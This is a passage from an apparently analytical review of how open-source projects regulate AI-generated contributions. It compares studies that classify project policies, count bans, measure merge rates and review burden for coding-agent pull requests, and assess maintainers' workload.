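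That list has no separate heading for Zig's main reason, developing future contributors. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) does include it, and reports that policies aim to preserve ways for newcomers to learn, protect maintainers' attention, and keep contributors accountable.

Yang and colleagues then sorted the 67 by the judgement behind their rules. Their examples are NetBSD and QEMU for the prohibitionist orientation and curl for the quality-first one. The table applies their definitions to the other cases.

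| Orientation | Projects among the 67 | What maintainers ask first | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitionist | 14 | Should this kind of work enter review at all? | Gentoo, NetBSD, Zig, QEMU until December 2026 |
| Boundary-and-accountability | 40 | Has the contributor met our conditions for using AI? | LLVM, Rust, the scientific Python libraries, Ghostty, the Linux kernel, QEMU since December 2026 |
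| Quality-first | 13 | Is it good enough, whatever tools its author used? | curl, Debian |

Some projects don't fit neatly into one group. The kernel has moved towards the quality-first group by dropping its trailer, but it still has separate guidelines for tool-generated work. NumPy moved the other way when it replaced its reviewers' discretion with a full AI policy. curl judges code by the same standards whether or not AI wrote it, but it has asked people who report vulnerabilities whether they used AI. tldraw is closed to outside contributors regardless of whether they use AI or how good a particular patch is. Yang and colleagues had similar trouble classifying projects, and found mixed reasoning in 23 of the 67.

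They also identified twelve strategies, in four groups:

- controlling what comes in, through bans, disclosure, and checks on licences and provenance;
- making someone answer for the work, through personal accountability, evidence such as test logs, and instructions for AI tools;
- protecting reviewers, through limits on a change's scope, caps on open PRs, sanctions, and stricter rules for security reports;
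- changing the surroundings, by moving to another platform or channel or by removing incentives such as curl's bounty.

Projects combine these rules freely. Yang and colleagues call 14 of the 67 projects prohibitionist, and 93% of those exclude some kind of AI work. So do 43% of the boundary-and-accountability projects, though they usually exclude something narrow, such as PRs that a model generated entirely. In total, at least 30 of the 67 projects refuse some kind of AI work, more than twice the number classed as prohibitionist.

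### Why the counts of bans differ

Other counts use different samples and different definitions of a ban. RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* began with 32 organisations and grew to 86, largely through tips from readers. Open Source Says No, a website that tracks bans, accepts suggestions from anyone and checks them automatically.

| Count | Where it looked | Policies found | Against AI contributions |
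|---|---|---|---|
| Hora and Robbes, May 2026 | 1,000 most-starred repositories | 118 | 26 (22%) discourage AI |
| Hora and colleagues, September 2026 | 2,000 most-starred repositories, plus 36 chosen by hand | 281 | 42 (14.9%) forbid AI code |
| Yang and colleagues, policies as of February 2026 | 800 most-starred repositories, plus linked projects | 67 | 14 (20.9%) prohibitionist |
| RedMonk, spring 2026 | 86 organisations, collected by hand | 72 | Names nine with bans |
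| Open Source Says No, 11 November 2026 | Suggested projects | Not comparable | 22 bans |

RedMonk found formal policies at 84% of the organisations on its list, compared with 12% of the popular repositories that Hora and colleagues searched. People send RedMonk tips about projects because they have policies, so its list can't show how common policies are. It is more useful for showing where bans occur. Bans first clustered in system software such as Gentoo, NetBSD and QEMU, then spread to desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP and games such as OpenTTD. RedMonk also finds that most policies put more weight on quality and reviewers' time than on copyright, though it acknowledges that other researchers might rate the policies differently.

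A sample of the most-starred GitHub repositories has the opposite bias. It tends to miss some of the strictest projects, because Gentoo and NetBSD don't develop mainly on GitHub and Zig has left it. Hora and colleagues partly corrected for this with their 36 additions.

The tracker's total of 22 bans is the figure to treat with the most caution. It leaves out at least five of the nine projects whose bans RedMonk names. It also includes partial bans, such as the rule at pdfcpu, a PDF tool, against work "created substantially" by AI. Two entries, a programming course and a list of add-ons for Claude, aren't software projects in the usual sense. QEMU's entry was last checked on 12 October, before the project relaxed its rule. For anyone who plans to contribute, the project's own file is therefore a more reliable source.

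Not every ban reflects a separate decision about AI. A few early policies have supplied the wording for strict rules, much as SymPy's policy did for permissive rules in scientific Python. Veloren, a video game project, presumes AI output to be "tainted", the word NetBSD uses. gh-dash, a program for viewing GitHub in a terminal, bans generated content "whether it be code or prose", which is Zig's wording. PostgREST, which builds web interfaces for databases, uses Gentoo's phrase "created with the assistance of".

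### Rules that change within months

Hora and colleagues also searched the 10,000 most-starred repositories for files devoted entirely to AI policy. They found 92, 8 of them created in 2025 and 84 in 2026. Maintainers had revised about half of them by late summer. The median length of the revised files rose from 45 lines to 50.

Only 31 of the 196 commit messages in these files' histories clearly explained the change. Of those 31 changes, eight concerned quality controls, seven concerned disclosure, five concerned accountability, and five made the policy easier to find. Three more restricted AI further, and three extended a policy to new activities such as AI-written reviews. Two of the restrictions barred AI from easy issues that came with instructions, similar to LLVM's rule for beginner tasks. Most of the explained changes therefore adjusted the conditions for using AI rather than whether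 a project allowed it.

Some projects changed their basic position. In August 2026, the contribution guide of Meilisearch, a search engine, required people to disclose their use of generative AI. By 11 November, according to Open Source Says No, the guide banned AI-generated content in "external contributions", including tests, descriptions and comments. The word "external" suggests that the company's own developers may still use AI.

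NetBox, a program for documenting computer networks, removed its prohibition on AI-generated pull requests and added guidance for coding agents to a file that the agents read.

It is harder to say which direction is more common. Hora and colleagues see no early sign of a move towards restriction, because the permissive share rose from 78% in the first count to 83.3% in the second. But the second count covered less popular repositories and more kinds of file, and used different categories. The first classed 51% of policies as welcoming AI, while the second classed only 7.1% as encouraging it. The first also counted policies that merely discouraged AI, such as the social network Mastodon's, as negative. These differences could easily account for the five-point rise. Following the same projects over time would answer the question better.

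### How agent-made pull requests fare

Studies generally find that projects merge a smaller share of PRs from agents than from people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined five repositories and found a merge rate of 41% for agents and 80% for people. The gap appeared in every repository and ranged from 16 to 58 percentage points. Almost all of the agent PRs came from the coding agent Devin.

Reviewers' judgement of the code explains only part of this gap. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' PRs and 53% of the people's, and projects merged about 95% of the approved PRs in both groups. Without such approval, projects merged 12% of the agents' PRs and 61% of the people's, and in most of those cases the authors merged their own work. Merges without outside approval made up about 8 of every 100 PRs from agents and 29 of every 100 from people, which accounts for just over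 half of the 39-point gap. Many of the people evidently had permission to change the code, so the people's overall merge rate of 80% is far too high a benchmark for a stranger's handwritten patch.

Comparing PRs by the same authors avoids this problem. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Watanabe and colleagues found that projects merged PRs made with Claude Code less often than handwritten PRs by the same people in the same projects. Authors might still give agents different tasks from those they do by hand. The same overview reports that larger changes fared worse for every agent studied, and that common reasons for rejection were duplicates, failing tests and reviewers abandoning the PR. A rule like Ghostty's, which requires small changes to accepted issues, addresses both duplicates and large changes.

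Agents look better on review time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median time from opening to merging was shorter for agents' PRs than for people's in every month studied. But this only covers merged PRs. If reviewers accept an agent's simple fixes quickly and leave its difficult changes open, the median will stay low while the queue grows. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises Zhong and colleagues' study of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

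The share of agents' PRs that received no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's PRs. Bots do much of the reviewing, so more review doesn't necessarily mean more work for maintainers. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agents' PRs had a recorded review, but 58% of those PRs had been reviewed by AI agents alone. People had reviewed about 30% of all the agents' PRs, though maintainers may also have read code without commenting. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' PRs were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on people's PRs.

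### What happens to maintainers' workload

The best evidence on workload is about GitHub's Copilot reviewer, a tool rather than a rule. Xu and colleagues compared maintainers whose projects had adopted it with those whose projects adopted it later. After adoption, maintainers dealt with about 14% more comments on each PR and 10% more PRs. If both increases apply to the same maintainer, that person has about 25% more comments to handle. Each maintainer also looked after slightly fewer repositories.

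After the initial rise, the number of PRs from people returned to its earlier level and eventually fell below that of the comparison group. Researchers who looked only at the first few months would have concluded that the AI reviewer attracted contributors. Studies of contribution rules will need to run long enough to detect any similar reversal.

Surveys show which measures maintainers and other practitioners would accept, but not whether those measures work. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt eleven measures.

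| Measure | Likely or very likely to adopt it |
|---|---|
| Stricter automatic tests | 73% |
| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs unreviewed | 71% |
| Checking that contributors understand their work | 67% |
| Requiring disclosure | 63% |
| Asking about intent or permission before review | 62% |
| AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% |
| Verified identity or vouching | 39% |
| More people to sort submissions | 34% |

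Support for a rule generally falls as it demands more effort from maintainers. Afroz and colleagues worry that the defences that take little effort will protect reviewers now but lose projects future contributors. Support for vouching is low, so few projects seem likely to copy Ghostty, though some respondents might change their minds after receiving many bad PRs.

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 239 people with review experience said that AI authorship alone was not a reason for rejection. They wanted a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, and someone who would answer questions and maintain the code. This supports rules about the contribution rather than the tool. But the answers are self-reported, and a reviewer who intends to be fair may still give up sooner on a PR that looks AI-generated.

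### Tests of the rules themselves

Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich's 2026 analysis of 385 AI policies is the closest thing to a before-and-after study of such policies. According to Hora and colleagues, projects that adopted a policy saw more disclosure, more maintainer engagement and richer review discussions. Rahman and colleagues describe these results as associations and add that code quality also differed, without saying whether it was better or worse.

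One would expect a disclosure rule to increase disclosure, but the increase doesn't show that reviewers saved any time. Richer discussion could mean that contributors explained their work better or that maintainers had to ask more questions. Projects that write a policy may also have more active maintainers to begin with.

Disclosure of AI use has risen sharply. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories behind widely used software and found declared AI use in 0.48% of commits in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026. The increase could come from new rules, wider AI use, or tools that add a label automatically. Contributors seem to risk little by disclosing, since *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found only slightly more scrutiny of commits that credited AI, and no sign of a backlash.

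Nobody appears to have measured how a ban, a cap on open PRs, a requirement to understand one's code or a vouching system affects maintainers' hours, the quality of merged code or the number of newcomers who stay. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the rules they catalogued work. Hora and colleagues leave to future research whether anyone follows the policies, and whether countermeasures reduce bad contributions without driving away good ones. Individual projects' experience can't show a rule's effect either, because other things usually change at the same time. For example, curl ended its rewards and switched platforms on the same day.

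Comparing one project before and after a rule would probably make the rule look more effective than it is. Maintainers tend to adopt rules when submissions are at their worst, and the next month is often better anyway. Models also improved so quickly in 2026 that the average submission might have become better without any rule. Xu and colleagues' method would correct for much of this, because projects adopted their policies on different dates during 2026.

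Researchers would also need to count the people who left. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey by Steinmacher and colleagues, which predates current AI tools, in which about 30% of people whose PRs had not been accepted said the experience had demotivated or discouraged them. Another older study they cite found that casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.73% of commits. If that is still roughly true, a project that shuts out strangers loses very little code in the first year, and a study that counts only commits would miss most of the harm.
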